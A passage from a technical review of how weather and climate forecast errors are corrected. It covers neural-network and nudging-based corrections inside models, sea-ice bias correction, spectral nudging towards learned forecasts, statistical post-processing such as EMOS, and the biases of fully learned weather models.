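This rescaling is exact only if error accumulates in proportion to time. Suppose a model adds 0.1 °C of error per hour. If existing error neither grows nor shrinks, the total reaches 1.2 °C after 12 hours, and dividing by 12 gives the right hourly correction. If existing error doubles every three hours, the total reaches 6.5 °C, and the correction is more than five times too strong. If damping shrinks existing error by a factor of $e$ every three hours, the total reaches only 0.29 °C, and the correction is a quarter of the right size.

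### From offline to online training at ECMWF

In 2020, Massimo Bonavita and Patrick Laloyaux published a neural network for correcting ECMWF's model. It treats each vertical column of the atmosphere separately, as most parameterisations do. In *Estimating Model Error Covariances with Artificial Neural Networks* (2022), they called the results promising for model errors that vary slowly.

*Online model error correction with neural networks in the incremental 4D-Var framework* (2022) tested neural-network 4D-Var on a simplified atmospheric model with deliberately wrong layer depths and a wrong time step. This method, already tried in a small chaotic system, adjusts the network's weights and the starting state together. It gave more accurate analyses and forecasts than training the network offline.

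In *Online model error correction with neural networks* (2024), Farchi, Bocquet and colleagues applied the method to ECMWF's full model. Their network has four hidden layers of 512 units and about 1.2 million parameters. Its inputs are an atmospheric column's temperature, surface pressure, vorticity (the rotation of the wind) and divergence (its spreading out), plus the location, time and date. It predicts corrections to those four variables. They first trained it offline on 1,370 days of operational analyses and tested it on 120 later days.

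On the test days, the network explained about 25 per cent of the mean squared increment for temperature, 24 per cent for surface pressure and 8 per cent for divergence. The 2020 network, trained on less than a tenth as many states, explained only 2 per cent for temperature on the same test. These tests used fields too coarse to show features much smaller than a thousand kilometres. When the fields included features about a quarter of that size, the new network's share fell to 12 per cent for temperature and 0.3 per cent for divergence, so the error it could predict was mostly large-scale.

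Temperature increments were also easier to predict in summer than in winter. Farchi and colleagues suggest that winter errors come more from misplaced fronts, while summer errors come more from recurring faults, such as a wrong depth for the cold layer that forms near the ground at night. A longer training record did not always help, because upgrades to the forecast model change its errors. The network seemed to learn best from the most recent 1,024 days.

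Offline accuracy was a poor guide to forecast accuracy. Farchi and colleagues compared two networks with nearly equal offline scores. One estimated the increment from the short forecast for the same moment, and the other from the analysis 12 hours earlier. In forecasts for the summer of 2022, the first increased the Z500 error in both hemispheres, while the second reduced it by 1 to 2 per cent. The second had learned to predict the error that will develop from the current state, which is the error a hybrid model has to correct.

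They then continued training the second network online through the same summer. This reduced temperature errors above 100 hPa by up to a further 30 per cent in the northern hemisphere, but made little difference lower down when they checked the forecasts against analyses. The model has large, slowly changing biases in the stratosphere, and a network can learn these quickly. Training and testing covered the same three months, so the experiment could not show whether the finished network would work in another year.

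### Training on random batches

Farchi, Chrust and colleagues (2026), in *Batched NN 4D-Var*, tested this with the same type of network. They trained it offline on four years of increments, from April 2017 to March 2021, and online on observations from 2024. They then ran 183 ten-day forecasts, starting one every second day of 2025. The hybrid recalculated its correction every three hours, which added less than 3 per cent to the computation needed for a forecast.

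The offline-trained network reduced errors in Z500 and in temperature at 850 hPa by up to about 4 per cent. The gain peaked after one to two days and then faded. The network explains about 25 per cent of the temperature increments, but the forecast gain is smaller, partly because removing 25 per cent of a mean squared error lowers the RMSE by only 13 per cent. The 25 per cent also applies only to large scales, and forecast error includes growth of the starting error, which the network was not trained to predict. Farchi and colleagues attribute much of the shortfall to the rescaling and to the network having learned without interacting with the model.

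They next tried three forms of online training, each working through 2024 in date order. The original form adjusted the starting state and the weights together in 12-hour windows. The other two kept the starting state fixed at the operational analysis and adjusted only the weights, in windows of 12 or 48 hours. Fixing the starting state prevents changes to it from masking model error, but the weights may then be adjusted to compensate for errors in the analysis.

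In forecasts made during the training year, both 12-hour versions were generally less accurate than the offline-trained network. The 48-hour version reduced the Z500 error by more than 10 per cent up to day 3. But each of those forecasts started three hours into a window, so the network had already trained on observations from the first 45 hours of the forecast period. On the 2025 forecasts, all three versions became less accurate the longer they had trained, and the large gain from 48-hour windows disappeared. These corrections had partly learned the weather on the particular dates used for training, as had the weight changes that Vonich and Hakim fitted to single dates.

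Farchi and colleagues then kept the 48-hour windows but drew them in random order. For each update they took eight windows, calculated a change $\delta\mathbf p_i$ to the weights from each one, and applied the average:

$$\mathbf p_{\text{new}}=\mathbf p_{\text{old}}+\frac18\sum_{i=1}^{8}\delta\mathbf p_i.$$

If the noise in different windows is unrelated, averaging over eight windows reduces it by a factor of about 2.8. The procedure closely resembles stochastic gradient descent, the usual way to train a neural network.

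This time, the 2025 forecasts improved on those of the offline-trained network as training went on, though not at every update. Updating on one random window at a time produced a similar but noisier trend, clearest for temperature. These updates used the same 2024 windows as the failed 48-hour run, so the order of the windows must have mattered. When the windows came in date order, the network probably kept adjusting to the latest season at the expense of earlier ones. The benefit of averaging is harder to isolate, because 183 updates covered the year's data eight times with batches of eight but only once with single windows.

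Smoothing alone can also lower a forecast's RMSE. To check for this, Farchi and colleagues compared the kinetic energy of the wind at 500 hPa in the hybrid and uncorrected models. In forecasts from January and February 2025, it looked the same in both models after five and ten days, so smoothing does not explain the gain.

The correction made forecasts worse in the tropics, so Farchi and colleagues switched it off between 30°S and 30°N, half the Earth's surface, in all these online experiments. Even then, the most significant losses of accuracy were in the tropics. The team suspects that the network should include humidity, which is neither an input nor a variable it corrects, and that three-hourly updates are too infrequent to capture the daily cycle. A network that processes one atmospheric column at a time may also fail to represent the region's organised storms.

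### Corrections in climate runs

Chen, Penny and colleagues (2022) at the US National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration (NOAA) trained networks to correct the FV3-GFS weather model. The ECMWF researchers cite this work to support their column design, because it gave no sign that information from neighbouring columns would make a correction much more accurate. *Benefits of Deterministic and Stochastic Tendency Adjustments in a Climate Model* (2023) lists the NOAA work among the state-dependent corrections that have improved the climate of a full atmospheric model.

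Better short forecasts do not guarantee that a model's long-term statistics will improve too. *Applying machine learning to improve simulations of a chaotic dynamical system* (2019) tested neural-network corrections in Lorenz's ring of weather variables. The corrections reduced the error of a single time step by up to about 40 per cent and improved one measure of the long-term distribution by up to about 15 per cent, but they did not discernibly improve the average state.

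For climate models, researchers often learn corrections from nudging instead of data assimilation. Nudging adds the term $(X_{\text{ref}}-X)/\tau$ to the equation for a variable $X$, pulling it towards a reference value $X_{\text{ref}}$ over a time $\tau$. If a model is 2 °C too warm and $\tau$ is one day, nudging cools it at 2 °C per day. A network can learn to predict these terms from the model's state, then supply them in a free run, which has no reference values.

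In 2021, Watt-Meyer, Bretherton and colleagues trained corrections on nudged simulations of past weather. *Correcting a coarse-grid climate model in multiple climates* instead nudged a 200 km version of NOAA's model towards two-year runs of a 25 km version, in the present climate and in climates with the sea surface 4 °C colder, 4 °C warmer and 8 °C warmer. The learned corrections improved spatial patterns in runs of just over five years in all four climates. Because the reference was the 25 km version, the network could not learn to correct faults that both versions shared.

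Chapman and Berner (2025), in *Improving Climate Bias and Variability via CNN‐Based State‐Dependent Model‐Error Corrections*, nudged the atmosphere of the Community Earth System Model towards ERA5. Their network reduced rainfall biases over land by 25 to 35 per cent, depending on the season, and outperformed a correction based only on average nudging terms. In the corrected model, the Madden–Julian Oscillation, a large area of tropical rain that travels eastward over weeks, also crossed the islands of Southeast Asia, which it fails to do in many climate models.

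Adding average corrections to a model as it runs can still remove much of its wind bias. Krinner, Champouillon and colleagues (2026), in *Iterative run-time bias corrections in an atmospheric GCM (LMDZ v6.3)*, nudged the winds of a French atmospheric model towards ERA5 for 1981–2000. They averaged the nudging terms for each time of day and time of year, then added the averages to free runs for 2001–2020. The error in the average winds fell by about 20 per cent near the ground and about 60 per cent for the west–east wind at 200 hPa. They then nudged the corrected model again, added the new average terms to the old ones, and repeated the process. The second correction improved the results substantially, but later ones mostly added little.

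Bach's theory predicts that repeated correction removes the observed bias in a linear system, but Bach knew of only two practical uses of the method, in Krinner's model and in a sea-ice model. Convergence was slow in Krinner's model. Successive rounds reduced the average size of the nudging needed for the January west–east wind from 0.50 to 0.35, 0.29 and then 0.26 m/s per day, which are reductions of 30, 17 and 10 per cent. Signs of over-correction appeared after about three repetitions, and the later rounds increased temperature errors at about 150 hPa near the poles.

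The wind correction improved other variables much less. It reduced the error in average sea-level pressure by 10 per cent at first and by 13 per cent after three repetitions. The lower atmosphere remained too cold overall. Krinner and colleagues had given up correcting temperature directly, because doing so upset model physics that had adjusted to the temperature bias. Warming the tropical atmosphere made it more stable and weakened convection. Water vapour then accumulated near the ground, evaporation fell, and the surface gained and lost energy at different rates.

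### Sea ice

Gregory (2023), in *Deep learning of systematic sea ice model errors from data assimilation increments*, trained a network on the corrections, or increments, that data assimilation made to a model's sea-ice concentration, the share of the sea that ice covers. The system assimilated satellite observations every five days from 1982 to 2017. Gregory, Bushuk and colleagues (2023), in *Machine learning for online sea ice bias correction within global ice-ocean simulations*, then used the network to correct the model every five days in a simulation of 2018 to 2022.

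To improve the network, they ran the model through the training years again, applying the network's correction and then the correction from data assimilation. They retrained the network to predict the sum of the two corrections, and did this three times. Unlike the original training data, the new runs contained states influenced by the network's corrections.

| Simulation, 2018–2022 | Arctic RMSE (percentage points) | Antarctic RMSE (percentage points) |
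|---|---|---|
| No correction | 17.8 | 20.0 |
| Original network | 15.9 | 16.1 |
| Retrained network | 13.9 | 14.1 |
| Data assimilation | 13.6 | 14.5 |

Correcting the model with the retrained network was about as accurate as using data assimilation, even though the network used no ice observations during the run. Gregory and colleagues infer that the assimilation had mostly been correcting systematic error. The runs did not drift or become unstable, but the Antarctic ice area jumped every five days because the network kept adding thin ice that the model then melted. The test was easier than a real forecast because the researchers prescribed the atmosphere from a reanalysis and nudged the sea-surface temperature towards observations.

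Gregory, Bushuk and colleagues (2025), in *Advancing global sea ice prediction capabilities using a fully-coupled climate model*, made 72 one-year ensemble forecasts with a model in which ice, ocean and atmosphere all affect one another. A correction network trained with a prescribed atmosphere removed too much ice. In forecasts started in March, Antarctic sea ice had almost disappeared by the following February.

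The physical model amplified the network's error. Thinner winter ice in the Weddell Sea let more heat escape from the ocean. The cooled surface water sank and mixed with deeper, warmer water, which slowed the growth of new ice. When sunlight returned in spring, the darker open water absorbed more of it and melted more ice. These feedbacks could not develop in the same way with a prescribed atmosphere.

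A second network, trained on increments from the coupled model, avoided the collapse. It more than halved the error in forecasts of Antarctic winter ice extent made four to six months ahead. Arctic forecasts improved in nearly all months, but Antarctic forecasts for January to April got worse.

### Pulling a physical model towards a learned forecast

In spectral nudging, another kind of hybrid, forecasters run a fully learned model such as GraphCast, then nudge only the large scales of the physical model towards the learned model's forecast. They do not need to estimate the physical model's error. At Environment and Climate Change Canada, Husain and colleagues (2025) nudged temperature and wind at scales larger than about 2,250 km. This extended the physical model's useful forecasts by up to 34 hours and improved its predicted tracks of tropical cyclones.

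In *Hybrid weather prediction using spectral nudging toward machine-learning forecasts*, Polichtchouk, Clare and colleagues (2026) did the same with ECMWF's 9 km model and a version of its learned model, AIFS. They nudged temperature and vorticity in features larger than about 2,000 km, with $\tau=12$ hours. In the earlier one-variable example, model error alone produces a forecast error of about 6 after four days, and nudging towards a perfect forecast with this $\tau$ would hold it at about 0.4. In practice, the learned forecast is imperfect, so the large scales take on its errors instead.

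In daily forecasts from June 2024 to February 2026, the hybrid gained up to a day and a half of forecast skill in the tropics and 12 to 18 hours elsewhere. The number of very poor six-day forecasts, those whose Z500 pattern had a correlation below 40 per cent with the real one, fell from 6 to 3 over Europe, from 14 to 9 over North America and from 12 to 5 over East Asia. Errors in predicted cyclone tracks shrank by up to about 50 km, while predictions of storm strength stayed about as good as before. Nudging added 13 per cent to the computation needed to run the physical model.

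The operational AIFS was still about a day better than the hybrid in the tropics and slightly better elsewhere. However, the hybrid kept the sharp features that AIFS smooths out, and its forecasts of surface wind were better up to day 5. Gains were smaller near the ground, typically 3 to 5 per cent when measured against weather stations. The height of the 50 hPa surface became less accurate because its average shifted slightly.

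Polichtchouk, Lang and colleagues extended the method to 50-member ensembles in *Hybrid ensemble forecasting combining physics-based and machine-learning predictions through spectral nudging* (2026). They nudged each physical member towards a learned member with the same starting state. They used a learned model trained on a form of the CRPS, because nudging towards forecasts from one trained only to minimise squared error would have given too little spread.

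Over 207 ensemble forecasts between October 2025 and May 2026, the hybrid gained up to two days of forecast skill in the tropics and about half a day elsewhere. The error of the ensemble mean fell more than the spread did, so the ensemble's reliability hardly changed or improved slightly. Because the learned members were not over-smoothed, these results are stronger evidence than the single forecasts that the large-scale prediction improved. Scores against weather stations improved by only 1 to 3 per cent for most surface variables, and forecasts of tropical dew point, a measure of humidity, were about 2 per cent worse during the first six days.

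Nudging can also make faults in the physical model harder to see. In a test of the single-forecast system, Polichtchouk and colleagues doubled the rate at which rising clouds mix with the surrounding air. This made the large-scale forecasts worse, especially in the tropics, but nudging roughly halved the loss of accuracy in upper-level temperature and wind. They advise developers to keep testing changes to the physics without nudging, much as Lorenz advised in 1982 for his statistical correction.

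## How do corrections applied after the forecast compare with ensembles?

Weather services can also correct a forecast model's output without changing the model, which is called post-processing. At weather stations, this reduces the CRPS of a raw ensemble by roughly 10 to 50 per cent, far more than corrections inside a weather model have achieved. Most of the gain comes from removing local bias and widening an ensemble that is too narrow, and a simple regression can do much of both. For the large-scale flow higher in the atmosphere, the gain is only a few per cent. The best post-processing methods need the ensemble as input, so they don't replace it.

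### From one regression to a whole distribution

In 1972 Glahn and Lowry introduced model output statistics (MOS), which relates past observations to past forecasts by regression. In the simplest case, this is a straight line for each station and lead time, which forecasters then use to correct new forecasts. In 2005 Tilmann Gneiting and colleagues extended the idea to ensembles. Their method, ensemble model output statistics (EMOS), replaces the members with a bell-shaped distribution for the observation $y$:

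$$y\sim\mathcal N\left(a+b\,\bar x,\; c+d\,s^2\right),$$

where $\bar x$ is the ensemble mean and $s^2$ the ensemble variance. The coefficients $a$ and $b$ correct the bias, and $c$ and $d$ correct the spread. Forecasters usually choose the four values that give the lowest average CRPS over past cases.

Suppose the fit for a station in a valley gives $a=-1.5$, $b=0.9$, $c=2$ and $d=2$. One night the ensemble has a mean of 5 °C and a spread of 1 °C. The corrected mean is $-1.5+0.9\times5=3$ °C, and the corrected variance is $2+2\times1=4$, so the corrected spread is 2 °C. A bell curve with the raw mean and spread gives practically no chance of frost, while the corrected curve gives 7 per cent. If the temperature is 1 °C, the raw curve has a CRPS of 3.4 and the corrected curve 1.2. If it is 5 °C, the raw curve scores better, 0.2 against 1.2, since the correction improves scores only on average.

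Rasp and Lerch (2018), in *Neural networks for post-processing ensemble weather forecasts*, used a neural network instead of straight lines to predict the mean and spread of the forecast distribution. Its inputs can include forecasts of other variables, such as cloud and humidity, and details of the station. This flexibility requires a larger training set, according to *Improving the sharpness in neural network-based parametric post-processing of ensemble forecasts* (2026).

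EMOS and these networks give a separate distribution for each place and lead time, so they do not show whether two towns will be warm on the same day. Member-by-member post-processing avoids this problem by correcting the ensemble mean and then scaling each member's distance from it, so every member remains a complete weather map.

### How smoothing alone reduces error

Some corrections produce a single forecast, which researchers often compare with the uncorrected single forecast. In that comparison, a correction can appear to remove model error when it has only smoothed the forecast.

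Training on squared error pulls a forecast towards the average of the possible outcomes, because the average has the lowest expected squared error. Suppose a storm is equally likely to bring a town 20 mm of rain or none. A model run that shows one of the two outcomes at random is right half the time and has a mean squared error of 200. A forecast of 10 mm is never right, but its mean squared error is 100.

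The same happens with a perfect model whose forecasts start from slightly wrong states. Let the forecast and the truth have the same mean and variance $C$, and let their correlation be $\rho$. The mean squared error is $2C(1-\rho)$. If we multiply the forecast's departure from normal by a factor $b$, the error becomes

$$C(1-2b\rho+b^2),$$

which is smallest at $b=\rho$, where it equals $C(1-\rho^2)$. The mean of a very large ensemble does better still, with an error of $C(1-\rho)$, because averaging removes only the part on which the members disagree. The table uses the earlier temperature example, with a standard deviation of 5 °C.

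| Correlation with the truth | Mean squared error, single forecast | Mean squared error, damped forecast | Mean squared error, ensemble mean | Standard deviation of damped forecast (°C) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 5.0 | 4.8 | 2.5 | 4.5 |
| 0.6 | 20.0 | 16.0 | 10.0 | 3.0 |
| 0.3 | 35.0 | 22.8 | 17.5 | 1.5 |
| 0 | 50.0 | 25.0 | 25.0 | 0 |

At saturation, the correlation between forecast and outcome is zero, so the damped forecast is the climatological mean. Its mean squared error is half that of the undamped forecast, even though there was no model error to remove. A neural network that takes the whole weather map as input can learn which features are unpredictable and smooth only those, so it could also approach the error of the ensemble mean at shorter lead times.

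### What to compare a correction with

The ensemble mean is also smooth, so it is a fairer baseline for RMSE than a single forecast. A correction that has a lower RMSE than the mean of a large ensemble must have removed some bias or used information that the ensemble lacked.

A comparison of probability forecasts should use CRPS and include an ensemble, because a single forecast gives no measure of uncertainty. In the example at saturation, a single forecast has an average CRPS of 5.6 °C, the climatological mean 4.0 and the full climatological distribution 2.8. Model error causes none of these differences. At a weather station, the raw ensemble is usually biased and too narrow, so it is too weak a baseline. A new method should also beat an ensemble calibrated with EMOS on the same past cases. Comparing the method with a correction that subtracts only the mean bias shows how much of the gain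 depends on the weather situation.

Researchers also need to check that a corrected single forecast varies as much from day to day as the real weather, and that it still predicts extremes. Testing extremes only on the days when the strongest winds occurred can mislead, because even the best possible ensemble mean will be too low on those days on average, and a forecast that exaggerates every wind may look better. Scoring the forecast probability of a strong wind over all days avoids this problem.

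### Temperature and wind near the ground

Rasp and Lerch trained their network on data from 2007 to 2015 and tested it on two-day temperature forecasts for about 500 German stations in 2016. The forecasts came from ECMWF's 50-member ensemble.

| Forecast | Mean CRPS (°C) |
|---|---|
| Raw ensemble | 1.16 |
| EMOS, same coefficients for all stations | 1.00 |
| EMOS, separate coefficients for each station | 0.90 |
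| EMOS for each station, with other variables | 0.80 |
| Neural network | 0.78 |

The network reduced the CRPS of the raw ensemble by 33 per cent, but EMOS with four coefficients per station achieved two-thirds of that reduction. The network's CRPS was less than 3 per cent lower than that of the version of EMOS that also used other variables. The raw ensemble's spread was 0.51 times its error, and post-processing raised this ratio to 0.95.

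Some of the bias came from differences in height between the stations and the model's terrain, rather than from errors in how the model calculates changes in the weather. The researchers had not adjusted the raw forecasts for these differences, and the station and terrain heights were among the network's most important inputs. If the model's terrain smooths out a hill, forecasts for a station on that hill will have a recurring error even if the model predicts the area's average temperature perfectly.

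*The EUPPBench postprocessing benchmark dataset v1.0* (Demaeyer, Bhend and colleagues, 2023) compared eight post-processing methods on ECMWF temperature forecasts, after a simple height adjustment. The forecasts ran up to five days ahead and covered stations in central and western Europe in 2017 and 2018. Post-processing reduced the CRPS by up to 50 per cent at short lead times and by 10 to 40 per cent on day 5, with larger improvements in the mountains than on the plains. Most of the methods performed about equally well, including one that subtracted the average error for the time of year and added random local variation. The exception was a neural network that processed each ensemble member separately, which had the lowest CRPS and did especially well above 1,000 m. Temperature was the only forecast variable the methods could use, so the networks had little chance to learn how errors depend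 on cloud or wind.

Local errors in wind forecasts can outweigh all the useful information in an ensemble. Kocsis and Baran (2026), in *AI and physics-based weather forecasting*, tested ECMWF's physical ensemble and the ensemble version of AIFS at 9,246 stations worldwide, from September to November 2025. On CRPS, both raw ensembles did worse than a climatological forecast made from the latest 50 observations at each station. After calibration, both were significantly better than that forecast up to day 11. When scored on the wind speed they gave a 5 per cent chance of being exceeded, the calibrated ensembles beat climatology by more than 30 per cent on day 1 and remained significantly better until day 8.

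The raw AIFS ensemble had a CRPS about 4 per cent higher than the physical ensemble's at all lead times. With EMOS applied to both, the physical ensemble was significantly better only up to day 4 and on day 15, so a local regression could remove much of the error behind the original gap. *Post-processing improves accuracy of Artificial Intelligence weather forecasts* (2025) reports a similar result for single AIFS forecasts, which gained about as much from an existing post-processing system as physical forecasts did.

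Calibration cannot supply the independent information that a second model may contain. If $F_1$ and $F_2$ are two forecast distributions, expressed as the probability of a value no higher than $x$, their equal blend has

$$\text{CRPS}_{\text{blend}}=\tfrac12(\text{CRPS}_1+\text{CRPS}_2)-\tfrac14\int(F_1-F_2)^2dx.$$

The last term means that disagreement between the models improves the blend relative to their average score. Sop Nkuiate, Evans and colleagues measured this effect for temperature at UK stations in *Value of Adding AI Weather Model Ensembles to a Multi-model Probabilistic Blend* (2026), with 80 per cent of the weight on the better model. Two days ahead, disagreement reduced the CRPS by about 12 per cent when they blended AIFS with the Met Office's UK ensemble, and by 9 per cent when they blended it with ECMWF's physical ensemble. AIFS was trained on ERA5, which ECMWF made with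 an earlier version of its physical model, so AIFS probably shares more errors with ECMWF's ensemble than with the Met Office's. In a separate test with the Met Office's global ensemble, calibrating both ensembles before blending improved the result, and calibrating again after blending improved it further.

### A correction that uses new observations

The largest recent gain in single forecasts comes from a study that did not compare its results with an ensemble. Peduto, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Observation-driven correction of numerical weather prediction for marine winds*, corrected the US Global Forecast System's wind forecasts over the North Atlantic. Their neural network uses recent measurements from ships, buoys and coastal stations, along with the Global Forecast System's forecasts for the same places. They trained it on data from 2015 onwards and tested it on the last tenth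 of the record, which ended in September 2024. The table gives the average size of the error in the wind vector, in metres per second.

| Lead time (hours) | Uncorrected forecast | Linear regression | Neural network |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.75 | 1.82 | 1.51 |
| 12 | 3.00 | 2.72 | 2.43 |
| 24 | 3.15 | 2.88 | 2.62 |
| 48 | 3.44 | 3.21 | 2.99 |

The network's gain falls from 45 per cent at one hour to 13 per cent at 48 hours. Linear regression, which also used recent observations, gained 34 per cent and 7 per cent at the same lead times. The early gain includes more than the correction of model error, because the new measurements also carry information about errors in the starting state and about local conditions that the model's grid cannot resolve. Even the ERA5 reanalysis differed from these measurements by 2.46 m/s on average.

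For the strongest 5 per cent of winds, the network lost its advantage after about 18 hours and was 5 to 7 per cent worse than the uncorrected forecast at 36 to 48 hours. Peduto and colleagues suggest that such winds are too rare in the training data and change too quickly. Smoothing would produce the same pattern, because they trained the network to minimise average error, which favours central values over extreme ones. They also selected these cases by observed wind speed, which puts any forecast that avoids extremes at a disadvantage. Without the ensemble mean or a calibrated ensemble as a baseline, it is impossible to tell how much of the 13 per cent gain at 48 hours came from smoothing and how much from removing systematic error.

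The percentage by which a correction reduces error normally falls as random errors grow, even if the correction keeps removing the same bias. A bias of 2 °C accounts for half of the mean squared error when random errors are about 2 °C, but only a tenth when they reach 6 °C.

### The flow higher up

Valleys and coastlines do not create large local biases in pressure and wind at 500 hPa. Grönquist, Dryden and colleagues (2020), in *Deep Learning for Post-Processing Ensemble Weather Forecasts*, trained networks on global two-day forecasts from 1999 to 2013 and tested them on 2016 and 2017. They compared RMSE with that of the ensemble mean, which is already smooth, so smoothing alone could explain little of the gain. Their best networks reduced the error by 7.9 per cent for temperature at 850 hPa, about 1.5 km up, but by only 2.6 per cent for geopotential height at 500 hPa (Z500). A linear regression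 at each grid point reduced it by 4.8 and 2.1 per cent respectively, so the networks improved little on a linear correction for Z500.

The gains in CRPS were larger. With five ensemble members as input, the networks scored 11 per cent better than the raw ten-member ensemble for temperature and 8 per cent better for Z500. Compared with the raw five members, the networks gained about 15 per cent for temperature and EMOS gained 5.5 per cent. Some of these gains may come from replacing a few members with a smooth curve. If we score the members themselves as the distribution, a reliable ensemble of $M$ members has an expected CRPS $1+1/M$ times that of a very large one, which is 20 per cent higher for five members and 10 per cent higher for ten.

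### Three to six weeks ahead

The errors of single forecasts are close to saturation at these lead times, so smoothing can help most. Bias also matters more than in daily forecasts, because the targets are averages over a week or two.

Mouatadid, Orenstein and colleagues (2022), in *Adaptive Bias Correction for Improved Subseasonal Forecasting*, combined three simple learned models. One corrects the forecast for each place and date, one corrects the climatological average, and one blends the forecast with recent observations. Skill was measured as the correlation between the forecast and observed patterns of departure from normal. Over the contiguous United States from 2018 to 2021, the method raised the skill of ECMWF forecasts for weeks 3–4 and 5–6 by 60 to 90 per cent for temperature, from a baseline of 0.18–0.25, and by 40 to 69 per cent for precipitation, from a baseline of 0.11–0.15.

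Damping every departure from normal by the same factor leaves this correlation unchanged, so that cannot explain the gain. The method also beat ECMWF's own bias correction and several others. When Mouatadid and colleagues applied the corrections to each ensemble member, CRPS improved as well. But the average dry bias in the ECMWF precipitation forecasts fell only from 8.1 to 6.2 mm, so removing the mean bias cannot account for most of the added skill for rain.

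Guan, Mouatadid and colleagues (2026), in *Advancing Subseasonal Forecasting with Machine Learning*, extended the approach to probability forecasts, training the correction directly on a probability score. They divided past weather into five equally likely categories and forecast the probability of each, worldwide, for weeks 3 and 4. Their skill score is 0 for a forecast that only matches climatology and 1 for a perfect one. In tests on 2016 to 2024, the raw ECMWF ensemble scored below 0 for temperature and pressure. ECMWF's standard correction, which compares each forecast with the model's own climate instead of the observed one, raised temperature skill to between 0.07 and 0.10. The learned correction raised it by a further 26 to 37 per cent, or about 0.02 to 0.04 in absolute terms, so the error score fell by only 2 to 4 per cent.

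Much of this improvement came from blending the forecast with recent observations and climatology rather than from correcting the model. The blending component alone beat ECMWF's standard correction for nearly every target, while the component that only adjusts the forecast's probabilities gained less. Forecasts of extremes also improved, with week 3 skill for the warmest 5 per cent of weeks rising by 51 per cent, from 0.07. A simple correction can also reduce skill. For rainfall during recorded floods, the raw ensemble had a small skill of 0.04 to 0.06, which ECMWF's standard correction reduced to almost nothing and the learned correction nearly doubled.

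The best evidence comes from an ECMWF contest for autumn 2025, in which teams submitted forecasts in real time, before the outcome was known. An entry by Guan and colleagues that combined two corrected systems came first for temperature, precipitation and pressure in both weeks. It beat 34 other teams, the bias-corrected ensembles of six forecast centres, and a combination of those six.

### Reforecasts and stale corrections

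A model upgrade can make a correction out of date. Suppose a model is 2 °C too warm and forecasters subtract 2 °C. If an upgrade reduces the bias to 0.5 °C, the old correction makes the new forecasts 1.5 °C too cold, which is worse than no correction. Upgrades are frequent. *Operational convection-permitting COSMO/ICON ensemble predictions at observation sites (CIENS)* (2025) describes an archive of regional forecasts from 2010 to 2023, a period in which the model's resolution, its physics and the method of generating the ensemble all changed. In May 2026, ECMWF upgraded both systems that Kocsis and Baran had tested, before they published their results.

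One remedy is to fit the correction only to recent forecasts, as Kocsis and Baran did with the latest 60 days. In the example, a month after the upgrade, a 60-day average still includes 30 days of forecasts from the old model, so it subtracts 1.25 °C and leaves the forecasts 0.75 °C too cold. A shorter window adapts faster but gives a noisier correction. If random errors are about 3 °C and unrelated from day to day, a 60-day average is uncertain by 0.4 °C and a 30-day average by 0.55 °C. When Kocsis and Baran tried 30 days, the fits became unstable for lead times beyond 10 days.

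Reforecasts avoid much of this trade-off. They are forecasts for past dates made with the current model, so a long record contains the errors of only one model version. Demaeyer and colleagues used reforecasts that ECMWF ran twice a week for the same calendar date in each of the previous 20 years. Two years of these runs gave 4,180 training cases. To save computation, each reforecast had 11 members instead of the 51 in the real forecasts. Demaeyer and colleagues chose 2017 and 2018 because ECMWF made few changes to its model in those years and none to its resolution.

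Old forecasts can still help train a correction after the forecast model has been upgraded. Rasp and Lerch trained a neural network on nine years of operational ECMWF forecasts, and it did 5 per cent better than when trained on the latest year alone, even though ECMWF had upgraded its model several times in that period. Ordinary EMOS gained almost nothing from the extra years, as expected for a method with so few coefficients to estimate.

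A correction based on reforecasts can still become less accurate as the climate changes. Subtracting a model's average error still works if the model warms along with the climate, but not if the error depends on something that is disappearing, such as snow cover. Climate change affects methods that blend in past averages more directly, because in a region warming by 0.3 °C per decade, the average of the last 20 years is about 0.3 °C too cold for the present. Mouatadid and colleagues suggest that recent regional changes, such as drier weather in the south-eastern United States and warmer coasts, may explain some of the bias that remained after their correction.

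## Which errors remain when the whole forecast model is learned?

A fully learned weather model has no hand-written formulas for clouds or mountain drag, so it avoids the biases those formulas cause. However, it inherits biases from the analyses used to train it, and it adds errors whenever one forecast step becomes the input for the next. Learned ensembles now have lower errors than ECMWF's physics-based ensemble for most variables and lead times. Where researchers have separated bias from random error, both have fallen, but beyond about three weeks nearly all of the improvement comes from lower bias.

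### Learning the step from one analysis to the next

GraphCast and AIFS take two atmospheric states six hours apart and predict the state six hours after the second. Developers train these networks on successive states from about 40 years of ERA5. A ten-day forecast takes 40 of these six-hour steps.

In the earlier one-temperature example, the physical model adds 1 °C too much at each step and keeps 0.9 of any existing error, so it ends up 10 °C too warm when it runs freely. The analyses are only 0.91 °C too warm, because observations correct the model at every cycle. A network trained on those analyses learns the model's step and the average correction together. Its long forecasts therefore settle at 0.91 °C too warm instead of 10 °C, and they appear unbiased when checked against the same analyses.

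Rasp, Babenko and colleagues (2026), in *WeatherNext 3*, give precipitation and surface temperature as examples of variables with known biases in analyses. To reduce the error a model inherits from these analyses, they trained part of WeatherNext 3, Google's newest learned ensemble, on weather-station readings and satellite-based rain estimates. They tested it on 2024 data from stations left out of the training. At short lead times, its CRPS for temperature was up to 40 per cent lower than that of ECMWF's physical ensemble and up to 30 per cent lower than that of its predecessor, WeatherNext 2. The comparison adjusted the other forecasts for station height but did not calibrate them. A local regression can often achieve a similar gain, but it needs past readings from the station, which WeatherNext 3 did not have.

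Training on stations also introduced strong biases in places with few stations, such as the Andes and the Himalayas. Rasp and colleagues greatly reduced these biases by adding values from the analyses at random locations.

A learned model can also lose accuracy when the analyses it starts from change. ECMWF's 2026 upgrade of its physical system altered the analyses used to start AIFS forecasts. Clare, Hahner and colleagues report in *Implementation of AIFS v2* that this increased the old AIFS's errors in near-surface temperature by up to 20 per cent. Further training on analyses from the new system restored the lost accuracy, except for a small loss in the Arctic.

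Other errors come from the network itself. *Nipping the Butterfly Effect in the Bud* (2026) found larger errors in forecasts made in repeated steps than in direct predictions at the same lead time. After a single one-hour step, the predicted weather maps looked real to an expert, but a network could still distinguish them from real ones. Developers therefore train models over several steps, so that the models learn to work from their own output. Without such training, a small learned ensemble in *Sonny-ENS* (Cheon, 2026) drifted in the tropics, and its Z500 error there was 146 per cent higher by day 15.

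ECMWF is also testing forecasts made directly from observations, without an analysis. ECMWF's *From observations to forecasts* (2026) describes the move to running them in real time. These forecasts avoid the biases of the physical model used to produce the analyses, but biased instruments could still introduce errors.

### Three ways to train the network

Let $x$ be the current state and $y$ the state one step later. GraphCast and the single-forecast version of AIFS use a network $f$ that minimises the mean squared error,

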